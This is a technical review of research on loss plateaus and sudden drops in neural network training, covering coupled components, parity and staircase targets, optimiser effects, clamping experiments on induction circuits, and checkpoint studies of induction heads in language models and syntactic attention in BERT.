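Bantzis and colleagues prove that in a deep ReLU network's fastest escape direction, the later layers have rank close to 1. The largest singular value in layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is only 2 at layer 16. They also show that early layers can have higher rank, by constructing a small dataset for which the first layer has rank 2 and all later layers have rank 1.

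Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study a later stage of training, near saddle points where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. Training that starts close enough to one of these points stays nearby for a long time. The small weights remain small but settle on a direction, much as they do near zero. In experiments, training then moved to another saddle point of the same kind, but Kumar and Haupt could not prove this step. They describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run as an open problem for deeper networks, and Bantzis and colleagues also only conjecture such dynamics.

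*Focus and Dilution* finds a similar sequence in a simplified attention model that starts from small weights. Training stays close to a low-dimensional structure for a long time and then abruptly leaves it in a new direction. The analysis approximates the training equations with linear ones around each saddle point in turn.

All these results depend on small initial weights, often smaller than people use in practice. The results make it plausible that plateaus in larger networks have the same cause, but a plateau in a language model could still have a different one.

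### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, a network learns to predict whether the number of ones in a few secret positions of a bit string is odd or even. For example, if the strings have ten bits and the secret positions are 2, 5 and 9, the answer for 0100100000 is "even" because only positions 2 and 5 contain ones. The network is trained only on strings and their answers, so it also has to learn which positions matter.

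A partial solution to parity is no more accurate than chance. Someone who has found positions 2 and 5 but not 9 is still right only half the time, because the missing bit flips the answer in half of all strings. Parity is about as pure an example of a multi-component task as one can build, and it doesn't require writing a product into the loss.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of networks on parities of k bits out of n. The networks learned the task after long plateaus that ended in sudden drops. On small instances, the number of steps grew like n^O(k), meaning n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to a known lower bound for statistical query algorithms, a broad class of methods that learn from averages over the data.

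Barak and colleagues argue that the network makes steady progress toward the answer. Their argument is based on a small difference between gradients, which they call the Fourier gap. The running time alone could suggest that the network finds the answer by chance, because a search through all possible sets of k positions would take about as long.

If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the answer y is the product of the secret bits (up to a choice of sign). A ReLU neuron that reads 31 bits with equal weights is active when most bits are +1. The size of the gradient on the weight of bit i is the average of y·xᵢ, counting a string as zero if the neuron is inactive. If i is a secret position, xᵢ cancels a factor in y and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, it adds a factor and gives a parity of k + 1 bits. This neuron's activity correlates more weakly with longer parities, so the secret positions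 receive larger gradients.

| Secret bits k | Gradient size on a secret bit | Gradient size on any other bit | Examples needed before the signal matches the sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | about 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | about 80,000 |

The secret positions stand out in both cases. But with four secret bits the signal is 29 times weaker, so it takes more than 800 times as many examples to average out the random variation between them.

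The weights on the secret bits thus grow slightly faster than the rest from the start. At first this hardly changes how well the output agrees with the parity, so the loss and accuracy stay at the level of guessing. The loss falls only when the secret bits dominate the neuron's response. In the four-parameter number problem, most of the plateau passes before any parameter has moved far. In the parity problem, according to Barak and colleagues, progress continues throughout the plateau, and one could track it by measuring the right quantity in the weights.

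Rawal and DeWeese's theorem does not cover this case, since the average of yx over all strings is zero for any parity of two or more bits. The signal in the table appears only because the neuron is nonlinear.

### Targets that reward partial solutions

Parity tasks are hard because there is nothing to find on the way. Compare two targets on bits written as ±1:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both targets depend on the same three bits. The second includes the term x₁, which gives the weight on the first bit a strong gradient straight away. Once the network responds to x₁, the term x₁x₂ strengthens the gradient for the second bit, and then x₁x₂x₃ does the same for the third. Targets like this, in which each term builds on earlier ones and adds a single new bit, have the staircase property.

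In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe and colleagues use the leap to measure how far a target departs from a staircase. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase above has leap 1 and the plain three-bit parity has leap 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ also has leap 3, because its second term adds three new variables at once.

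Their main conjecture is that when only a few of the d input variables matter, training time grows like d^max(Leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. With 100 variables, that means 10,000 for the staircase and 1,000,000 for the three-bit parity, ignoring constants. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks learning a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, with extra assumptions about how the training runs. In the cases they prove, the network learns the relevant variables in sequence, moving from one saddle point to the next.

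If the conjecture about the leap is right, the length of the plateau depends on how many components the network has to find before any of them lowers the loss. A ten-component task can then be much easier than a three-component one, as long as each new component lowers the loss when added to the ones already in place. This corrects the original hypothesis of Jermyn and Shlegeris, who expected more components to produce longer plateaus.

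It also means a dataset can remove a plateau that the task would otherwise cause. Text that contains easier versions of a skill may act like the lower steps of a staircase, although the theorems don't cover language.

### S-curves without coupled components

Jermyn and Shlegeris asked whether any S-curves cannot be thought of as learning a multi-component task. Older work on plateaus supplies candidates.

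Several theoretical results on plateaus come from the teacher-student setting, in which one network learns to match the outputs of another, fixed network. In the 1990s, Saad and Solla studied students whose hidden units must each learn to match a different teacher unit. Early in training, the student's units all become similar, each partly matching several teacher units, and the loss stalls until they begin to specialise. Fukumizu and Amari (2000) traced such plateaus to the geometry of the loss around networks with duplicate units, using the constructions that Zhang, Saxe and Latham later extended to attention.

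*Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) revisits Fukumizu and Amari's smallest example, a network with one input, one output and two hidden neurons that computes v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x). If the two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and never separate. If their weights differ by a small amount δ, their gradients differ roughly in proportion to δ. Near the saddle point the difference therefore grows exponentially, and the plateau lasts for a time proportional to log(1/δ). Maleknia and Sato also report earlier work in which randomness in the choice of examples pushed the neurons together and made the plateau longer.

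The network adds the outputs of these two neurons rather than multiplying them. Each neuron has a useful gradient, but the two gradients point the same way. We can still call the neurons two components, and holding one at its correct value would probably shorten the plateau, because the other would have a clear remainder to fit. Shortening a plateau by fixing one component therefore does not prove that the components multiply each other.

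A single neuron gives a cleaner counterexample. Suppose the input x is a random Gaussian vector with d entries, and a teacher neuron produces an answer that depends only on u · x, the position of x along a hidden direction u. The student is one neuron with the same response function and a weight vector w of length 1, so it only has to learn the direction. Let m = w · u be the overlap between w and u. The information exponent, which Rawal and DeWeese take from Ben Arous and colleagues (2021), is the degree of the lowest-order part of the response function that carries information about u. It equals 1 if the answer has some linear correlation with x.

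For a response function made of a single part of degree k (a Hermite polynomial, scaled to unit size), the equation is

dm/dt = k m^(k−1)(1 − m²)

In high dimensions, the starting overlap is around 1/√d, or about 0.01 for d = 10,000. The overlap grows from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 0.5 units of time when k = 1, 2 when k = 2, 33 when k = 3 and 1,250 when k = 4. Training with random examples takes longer because the steps must be small enough for the weak signal to outweigh the noise.

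With k = 3, a single neuron learning a single direction shows a long plateau and then a sharp drop in loss. The cubic response can be described as multiplying three copies of the same overlap, but the copies are not separate components because they cannot be right or wrong independently. So this shape does not require multiple components, unless "component" is defined so broadly that every plateau has several.

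A skill can also plateau because the network is still learning another one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a two-layer network with Adam on two separate two-bit parities, one appearing a tenth as often as the other. The rarer task began to improve rapidly only when the network had finished learning the more common one. It took about twice as long to learn as the common task, although the frequencies alone would suggest ten times as long. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

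Each parity is itself a coupled task, so this experiment doesn't rule out coupling as the cause of the plateau. Liu and colleagues' Geometry model removes this doubt because nothing in it couples the skills. Each skill is a separate direction in a space of 1,000 parameters, at right angles to the others, and has its own term in the loss. Under ordinary gradient descent, each skill improves fastest at the start. But when Liu and colleagues used sign descent, a relative of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient, the second skill barely improved until the first was complete.

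In this model, sign descent delays the rare skill because the common skill's gradient is larger in almost every entry and so determines almost every sign. The rare skill is learned once the common skill's gradient has shrunk. Since the total movement per step is fixed, the second skill then takes as long to learn as the first, so it finishes at about twice the time. This factor approaches two however rare the second skill is. Under ordinary gradient descent, the factor grows in proportion to the imbalance between the skills, and Adam lies between the two methods. With many skills, the effect is clearest when a few are much more common than the rest, and the later curves are often smoother.

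Liu and colleagues also describe a Domino effect caused by dependence, where the network learns the parity of bits 1 to 4 after it has learned the parities of bits 1 and 2 and of bits 3 and 4. This is another form of staircase. The four-bit parity has a multi-component structure, and the network learns it later because it uses the two-bit parities.

Setting the causes side by side shows how much they have in common:

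| Cause of the plateau | What grows | Early growth rate | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of N small factors | Each factor w | w^(N−1) | log(1/w) for N = 2, 1/w^(N−2) for N ≥ 3 |
| Duplicate units | The difference δ between them | Proportional to δ | log(1/δ) |
| One neuron, information exponent k | The overlap m | Proportional to m^(k−1) | log(1/m) for k = 2, 1/m^(k−2) for k ≥ 3 |
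| A more common skill under sign descent | The share of each step left for the rarer skill | Set by the other skill | The time the other skill takes |

In the first three rows, the rate of growth is proportional to a power of the progress so far. (The last column uses the starting values of w, δ and m.) Any such system that starts small will barely change at first and then change quickly, whatever the growing quantity is. A neuron with information exponent 3 follows the same early law as a product of three factors, so fitting an equation to the plateau cannot distinguish the two. The Domino effect between independent skills has a different mathematical form but can produce much the same curve for the later skill.

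### When theory predicts no plateau

Large initial weights can remove the plateau without removing the coupling. For example, suppose a model's output is the sum of 10,000 products aᵢbᵢ and its target is 1. Every parameter starts at +1 or −1, with the signs arranged so that the products cancel and the output is 0. Each parameter's gradient still depends on its partner, as in the two-number problem, but every partner already has size 1. Each parameter has to move by only about 1/20,000 for the output to reach its target, and the error shrinks exponentially from the first step.

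In the lazy regime, which occurs in wide networks with large enough initial weights, the parameters stay so close to their starting values that the output is almost a linear function of them. Under squared error, the loss is then a sum of decaying exponentials, which always falls fastest at the start. Zhang, Saxe and Latham note that the loss of the same architecture can fall in stages or smoothly, depending only on the initialisation.

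Learning is smooth in the lazy regime, but the network does not form new internal features. Bantzis and colleagues point out that networks in this regime cannot learn some functions that they can learn when their weights move further. Raising the initial weights until the plateau disappears may therefore leave the network unable to solve the task.

The choice of optimiser matters just as much. Muon, an optimiser that developers have begun to use for large language models, modifies the gradient of each weight matrix so that all its non-zero singular values are about equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version, Spectral GD, on two-layer linear networks. Plain gradient descent learns patterns one after another, escaping a saddle point before each. Spectral GD starts learning all the patterns at once and at the same speed. Both layers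 grow at a constant rate, so their product grows like t², and a pattern of strength s takes a time proportional to √s to learn. Weak patterns are therefore finished first.

A product that grows like t² starts slowly, so the curve still bends gently at the beginning, but it no longer has the long plateau that depends on the size of the initial weights. The analysis gives a similar result for linear attention, where gradient descent learns the heads one by one and Spectral GD learns them together.

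Using an optimiser that avoids the stages can change which solution a network learns as well as how long it takes to learn it, at least in small networks. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small network on the same simple mapping with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but showed it only some of the combinations. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution that also worked for the unseen combinations. Spectral GD fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the others.

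Muon-like updates can also cause a plateau. Their step length does not shrink as the gradient does, so training can overshoot and bounce between two points while the average loss stays flat. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied such oscillations in 33 teacher-student configurations. They lasted for thousands of steps, during which the student's most important input directions matched the teacher's or were still moving towards them. In six of the clearest cases, Kumar kept only these directions and refitted the output layer, which cut the loss by a factor of about 5 to 11. This shows that the directions were already useful for prediction.

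Kumar also switched a plateau on and off by freezing and unfreezing the later layers of a deep network. While they were frozen, the first layer continued to align with the teacher, but the average loss hardly changed. Unfreezing them let the loss fall again. In the deep networks, both the approximation that practical Muon uses in place of exact updates and the momentum settings that Kumar tried disrupted the effect.

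## Experiments that fix part of a small transformer during training

Coupled components, duplicate units and a single neuron with a weak signal can all produce the same plateau and drop, so a transformer's loss curve does not show which was responsible. Clamping tests for coupling directly by holding chosen activations (the numbers a network computes from its input) at their correct values throughout training, so that the network learns only the remaining components. If coupling causes the drop, the loss should follow a smooth exponential curve when the experimenter supplies all but one component.

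The number problem shows the expected pattern. With three parameters that start at 0.01, fixing one of them at 1 reduces the time to reach half the target from 99 units to 4.6. Fixing two of them reduces it to 0.7 and removes the plateau.

### Clamping compared with measuring checkpoints

It is easier to train a network normally and measure its checkpoints afterwards. Researchers look for a progress measure, a quantity inside the network that moves before the score does. Aaditya Singh and colleagues compared this method with clamping in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using their three-vector version of the 2022 toy model. The loss is

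L = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (a\*ᵢb\*ⱼc\*ₖ − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

where the stars mark the targets. With nothing clamped, the loss had a long plateau and then a sudden drop. Clamping c made learning faster but did not remove the drop. With both b and c clamped, the loss reduces to ½|b\*|²|c\*|²|a\* − a|², and gradient flow gives

da/dt = |b\*|²|c\*|²(a\* − a)

This has the same form as the one-parameter problem, and in the simulation the loss did follow a smooth exponential.

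Singh and colleagues also tracked *a* through an unclamped run, measuring how closely it pointed along its target and the loss of each checkpoint after swapping in the correct *b* and *c*. Both measures stayed flat and then changed suddenly, although *a* learns smoothly when *b* and *c* are already right. In an unclamped run, *a* has little gradient until *b* and *c* improve, so measurements of *a* also jump. Checkpoints show when a component improved, but not whether it was hard to learn or only lacked a gradient.

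### A task that needs an induction circuit

For the transformer experiments, Singh and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contains two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image that shows one of the same two characters. The network has to give the query's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network cannot learn a fixed label for each character and has to read the answer from the sequence.

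The default version has 50 characters and five labels, which gives 78,400 training sequences. A separate vision network, which does not change during training, turns the images into vectors. The transformer has two layers of eight attention heads and no other processing layers between them. A full training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

An induction circuit solves this task by finding the label whose image matches the query and copying that label to the output.

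The network first reached a plateau with 50% accuracy and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. It had learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the sequence, but it gave both about equal probability. Guessing among all five labels would give only 20% accuracy. The loss then dropped to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The trained network also did well on new characters and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training, so it had not just memorised the sequences.

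### Supplying the circuit one part at a time

Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five steps:

1. A layer-1 head attends to the previous position.
2. It copies what it finds there into the current position.
3. The layer-2 head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of each position's vector.
4. It matches the query with the right key.
5. It copies the label from the matching position to the output.

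The match operation consists of steps 1, 2 and 4, plus the part of step 3 that concerns queries and keys. The copy operation consists of step 5 and the part of step 3 that concerns values. Singh and colleagues switched off all layer-2 heads except the strongest, Head 3, to keep the circuit simple.

Fixing weights was a poor way to supply a step. A new layer 2 trained on top of layer 1 from a finished network learned much faster if both layers came from the same initial weights. In finished networks that started from different initial weights, layer 1 did the same job but stored its results along different directions of the vector. The experiments therefore fixed activations instead.

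The first experiment fixed one layer-1 head so that it always attended to the previous position. This hardly changed the shape of the curve, even though researchers often use this attention pattern as a sign that an induction circuit is forming.

Next they supplied all of layer 1, giving the layer-2 head perfect information about each previous position for its matching and the original sequence for its copying. The jump remained but became much sharper.

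Fixing the layer-2 head's attention on the correct label supplied the whole match operation. The network then had only copying left to learn, and the loss fell in a smooth exponential. In another experiment, the head's attention scores for the two labels were used directly as the network's output scores, which supplied copying instead. The loss curve still had a short plateau and then a quick drop, so the match operation itself still contained coupled parts. Supplying layer 1 and copying together made the curve close to exponential again.

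| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve | Length of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Layer 1, layer-2 matching, copying | Plateau, then a jump | About 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Rest of layer 1, layer-2 matching, copying | Much the same | Not reported |
| All of layer 1 | Layer-2 matching, copying | Sharper jump | About 75,000 iterations |
| Match operation | Copying | Smooth exponential | No jump |
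| Copying | Layer 1, layer-2 matching | Short plateau, quick jump | About 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | Layer-2 matching | Close to exponential | No jump |

From these runs, Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the jump: layer 1, layer-2 matching, and copying. The jump remained whenever the model still had to learn at least two of them, and it disappeared in both runs where the model had to learn only one. Earlier accounts of induction heads had focused on matching and often assumed that copying was easy. No run left only layer 1 to learn, so we don't know whether it would also learn smoothly by itself.

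Both subcircuits that learned smoothly multiply two matrices together. Layer-2 matching uses query and key matrices, and copying uses value and output matrices. A product of matrices therefore does not always cause a plateau. This fits the theory, in which a product learns without delay if its factors start at an ordinary size and let enough of the signal through. The number of matrices in a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of how many components cause its plateau.

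### Why more characters and more labels delay different steps

The jump came later when there were more characters or more labels. The unclamped loss curves don't show why, so Singh and colleagues repeated the clamped runs on each version of the task. When only layer-2 matching was left to learn, more characters slowed learning but more labels did not. The reverse was true when only copying was left.

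This makes sense if the harder versions require more precision. The layer-2 head has to score the matching image higher than the other one. With more characters, more of them look alike, so the query and key matrices must make finer distinctions. The number of characters hardly affects copying because the head copies only labels. With more labels, the value and output matrices have to carry more of them without mixing them up, but the attention pattern still only has to choose between two positions.

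A coupled circuit cannot work until its slowest part is ready, so a delay in either subcircuit delays the jump. When only layer 1 was supplied, both changes to the data slowed the joint learning of matching and copying, so this did not separate the two effects. Most of these results held across five sets of initial weights, though in some runs the full network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

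### Heads that add up and steps that multiply

The full network develops several induction heads, and their effects add up. After training, Singh and colleagues removed Head 3, the strongest head, and accuracy stayed at about 98%, so the weaker heads together could replace it. Accuracy was also about 98% when they kept Head 3 and removed the other seven layer-2 heads. Removing any one of the weaker heads alone made almost no difference.

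The sharp jump occurs even when only one layer-2 head is active. Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times from the same initial weights, each time with a different layer-2 head active, and every run had a plateau followed by a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites the same experiments as evidence that many heads develop gradually and that their combined effect produces the jump. That explanation is easy to confuse with the finding about subcircuits, but the combined effect of many heads can't cause the jump when only one layer-2 head is active.

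Extra heads made the jump come earlier. Each head adds its own contribution to the output, so one good head lowers the loss even if the others are useless, and having several heads gives the network more chances to form a good one early. Within a circuit, however, matching and copying are useless without each other, so adding more steps means that more things have to be right at once.

Three layer-1 heads attended to the previous position, and each could support at least one of the strongest layer-2 heads. A trained network may therefore contain several overlapping copies of the same coupled circuit.

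### What changes during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu looked for progress during the plateau in a network with only one attention head. For most experiments they used the task of adding neighbouring numbers modulo 17, with 16 numbers per sequence. Each output after the first depends on two input positions. They measured attention progress as the share of total attention, in absolute value, that went to the positions each output needed.

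This share rose from near 0 to about 0.8 during training, more gradually than accuracy did. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely moved, which is the kind of hidden improvement the coupling hypothesis predicts.

The network's outputs also became repetitive. Within about 50 steps, around 80% of output numbers matched the next one. The vectors behind the outputs, apart from the first, became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Neither pattern was present at the start, so training must have produced them. Both faded as attention improved.

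To test whether attention was causing these changes, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant. Using a factor of 10 from the first step made the network learn faster, and the similarity between vectors peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition. The factor of 10 also helped when they introduced it at step 25, 50 or 75.

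The bias increased the influence of the correct positions without giving the network a finished attention pattern. This strengthened both the signal to the layers that process those positions and the gradient on the attention weights. When one part of a coupled problem is learned faster, the other should be too, and these runs suggest that it was.

Another experiment reused the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and the query and key matrices from a trained network and retrained the remaining layers, which removed any significant plateau. Reusing the trained value and output matrices as well made learning slightly faster still. But the plateau remained when the experiment reused only the trained feed-forward layer (which processes each position separately after attention), or only the trained embeddings and output layer. In this task, the plateau depends mainly on how slowly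 the network learns its attention pattern.

Gopalani and Hu also trained a network to repeat the first input number at every output position, and its loss had no noticeable plateau. This task also requires the network to select information, but after the first output, the network can read the correct answer from any earlier output as well as from the first input, which probably makes the attention pattern easier to learn.

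### How the data determine when the jump comes

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how this kind of repetition affects the length of a plateau. In their simplest task, the input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d entries, and the correct output is the last vector multiplied by an unknown matrix W\*. The network has to learn both the matrix and which vector to attend to.

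Attention starts out equally divided, so the relevant vector gets only 1/T of it. Let w measure how far the network's matrix has grown towards W\*, and let Δa be the relevant position's attention score minus that of the others. Both start at zero. Near the start, they follow

dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa)/(T√d)

dΔa/dt ≈ w/(T√d)

At first only w grows, because even equally divided attention lets through a little of the relevant vector, while the attention score has no gradient until the matrix has learned something. From then on, the weights and the attention improve each other. Both quantities grow exponentially at a rate of 1/(T√d), so the plateau lasts for a time proportional to T√d, up to a logarithmic factor. Doubling the sequence length T or quadrupling the dimension d roughly doubles the length of the plateau.

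Repeating the relevant vector B times in each sequence gives it B times as much attention at the start. The plateau then lasts as long as it would if the sequence were B times shorter. In simulations of this simple model, Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to T/B and to the square root of d.

They also studied repetition across sequences. With probability p, they replaced the relevant vector by one particular vector that stayed the same throughout training. The network learned the correct output for this common vector first, which gave it a reason to attend to the relevant position, and that attention then helped it learn the rest of the matrix. According to the theory, this divides the length of the plateau by

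√(p²d + (1 − p)²)

For d = 256 and p = 0.25, the plateau was about a quarter as long. The benefit also appeared on test data without repetition. The network still had to learn the full matrix, so faster progress on a small part of one component sped up the whole process.

In two-layer transformers trained with Adam, the same changes to the data moved the jump in the same direction, but the plateau grew roughly like d^1.29 · T^0.80 instead of d^0.5 · T. In a smaller comparison, ordinary stochastic gradient descent took up to almost a hundred times as long as Adam on the hardest tasks.

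Zucchet and colleagues then tested a recall task that normally requires an induction circuit. The network reads a list of paired tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and has to give its partner. The attention patterns in both layers developed together, and there was only one jump. The time until the jump grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it nearly five times as long. They suggest, but did not separately test, that the exponent is so high because each layer has to find a sparse attention pattern (one concentrated on very few positions), and the two difficulties multiply.

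In the recall task, repetition within sequences made the jump happen up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences made it happen up to twice as soon. Too much repetition led to solutions that failed on ordinary data. For example, if the queried pair often appears several times, the network can do well by choosing the most frequent partner without using the query. In that case, an earlier jump in training performance is not evidence that the network has learned the intended circuit.

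### Does clamping only make the task easier?

A clamped network has less to learn, and an easier task might have a smooth curve for reasons unrelated to coupling. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that supplying layer 1 also helped in another way. In an ordinary network, the copied image and the original label share one vector, and layer 2 has to separate them, but the clamp provided them separately. The jump still occurred with this extra help, which is evidence that matching and copying are coupled, but the help makes it hard to interpret how much faster the network learned.

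The transformer's jump also shrank from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000 or 50,000, which the toy number problem does not predict. In that problem, supplying parameters shortens the wait before the rise but has little effect on the length of the rise. The product takes about two units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its target, whether one, two or three parameters are left to learn. Some of the shortening in the transformer may reflect an easier task.

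Making a task smaller does not necessarily remove the plateau. The finished feed-forward layer in Gopalani and Hu's experiment also left less to learn, but the plateau remained. This control is imperfect because a feed-forward layer from one run may not suit the vectors that a newly trained attention layer produces. Another control, the three-number model of Muşat and colleagues, also left less to learn but still produced a jump. In that model, the coupled components were missing at the start, whereas Singh and colleagues supplied them.

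*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a task that a network normally learns in several stages. Networks restricted to the circuit from an earlier stage stayed at that stage's accuracy, while a network that had the final circuit from the start went straight to 100%. Supplying part of a solution was not enough to remove the limits on learning.

Singh and colleagues also clamped one layer-2 head's attention to various mixtures of the correct and incorrect labels, and left the other heads free to learn. As the head became less informative, the curve went from exponential to a slower exponential, then to the usual plateau and jump when the head attended equally to both labels. When the head attended only to the wrong label, the curve became exponential again. The network had learned to copy both labels from the sequence and subtract the wrong one. So the plateau disappeared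 as long as the clamp distinguished the two labels, even if the head attended to the wrong one.

The experiments with more characters and more labels provide the strongest evidence that the clamps do not simply make the task easier overall. The clamps helped in the same way in every version of the task, but adding characters slowed only matching and adding labels slowed only copying, a pattern that a general reduction in difficulty would not produce.

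### Curves judged by eye

Singh and colleagues classified the curves by eye, without fitting an exponential to each one or defining how much it could deviate before it counted as a jump. The unclamped network and the network that learned only copying probably differ enough that this doesn't matter when comparing them. It matters more for layer-2 matching, whose curve they describe only as "more exponential". They report that the main results held across all five sets of initial weights, which reduces the chance that one unusual run misled them but doesn't give an objective definition of a jump.

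Zucchet and colleagues avoided this problem by using thresholds to measure how long a plateau lasted. They counted the plateau as over when the loss had fallen to 20% of its initial value in most of the matrix task's experiments, and when accuracy reached 5% in the recall task. Most of their fitted power laws explained more than 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the plateau's length. This supports their conclusions about timing, but a threshold doesn't show the shape of the curve, because a slow exponential and a long plateau can cross it at the same step.

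The choice of threshold for the end of the plateau can also matter. For transformers trained with repetition across sequences, Zucchet and colleagues instead set it at 40% of the initial loss, because the speed of learning after the jump varied so much. No power law fitted those results well.

### Evidence from larger networks

The clamping experiments use networks far smaller than practical language models, on tasks with a known solution. Gopalani and Hu found repetition and nearly parallel vectors early in the training of two families of language models, but they did not change those models' attention during training. Some features of the plateau therefore also occur in larger models, but these results don't establish that the same coupling caused them.

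An experiment by Olsson and colleagues comes closer to a test. Barez and colleagues explain that this experiment changed the attention calculation so that it already included information about the previous token. One-layer models, which normally cannot form an induction circuit, then developed an ability to use earlier text that they otherwise lack. In deeper models, the jump came earlier in training. We would expect this if the later head normally depends on the earlier one, but the experiment did not supply all the components except one, as a full test would.

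In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead changed how much weight some training tokens had in a language model's loss. Giving more weight to tokens associated with induction made induction heads form earlier and become stronger, while suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. The model was tiny, with 3 million parameters according to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), but it learned from text rather than from a task built around one circuit.

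The timing of such a change also matters. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes runs with identical initial weights and data order that differed only in when the induction tokens received extra weight. Adding the extra weight early in training delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly, while adding it later made them form faster. Coupling can explain why the early change would have little effect, since the other components are not yet in place, but not why it would do harm.

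Clamping a large language model would be a more direct test, but researchers would first need to know the relevant circuit and how to supply its correct activations. Singh and colleagues estimate that each training iteration of a clamped network takes about three times as much computation as a progress measure. If the remaining subcircuit learns quickly enough, the whole experiment could still take less computation than studying a full run.

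## Observations of language models across checkpoints and seeds

Most of the evidence about sudden jumps in language models trained on ordinary text comes from saved checkpoints. Researchers use them to find when a skill appears and what changes inside the network at about the same time. Two changes can coincide without either causing the other, so the better studies also intervene on the network or repeat the training run with other seeds.

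### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues reported the best-known jump in 2022. They followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. To measure how well a model uses earlier text, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

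They also tested the attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. In the same window of training, some heads began to attend to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one, as the later head of an induction circuit does. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed neither the jump nor the bump in the loss.

Predictions for individual words changed as copying would change them. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at predicting the last token of the recurring phrase "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all the benefit of earlier text. They did not run this test on their largest models, and they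 note that other pairs of cooperating heads might form during the same period of training.

Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one, at step numbers that doubled each time. The large models with up to 810 million parameters have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window where the jump occurs. Each model was trained once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. The jump's similar timing across sizes is striking, but these runs provide little evidence about how much that timing depends on chance.

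*What needs to go right for an induction head?* later used clamping runs to show that steps of the circuit depend on one another in a small transformer. Studies with many seeds have since measured how much the timing varies.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied a jump in BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "birds build ugly nests", for example, one head might attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "build". Chen and colleagues measured this syntactic attention by comparing the best heads' links between words with the grammatical annotations in a newspaper corpus.

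They measured grammatical ability separately, using pairs of sentences where only one is acceptable. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

With all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention appeared at the start of this drop and soon levelled off while the loss kept falling. The grammar score then began its own sharp rise. Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding the step t at which

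[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, where f is the measure in question and Δ is a fixed interval, such as 5,000 steps. This is the point where the curve speeds up most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the formula can date a jump but cannot establish that there was one. For that, one has to look at the curve itself.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the grammar jump depended on syntactic attention by adding a loss term that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The last column is the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task.

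| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty lasted throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. This is good evidence that the grammar jump depends on syntactic attention. But the grammar score still reached 0.67, well above guessing, so much grammatical ability can develop without syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned through syntactic attention. The penalty also discourages attention that is useful for reasons that have little to do with grammar, such as attention to an adjective when predicting its noun.

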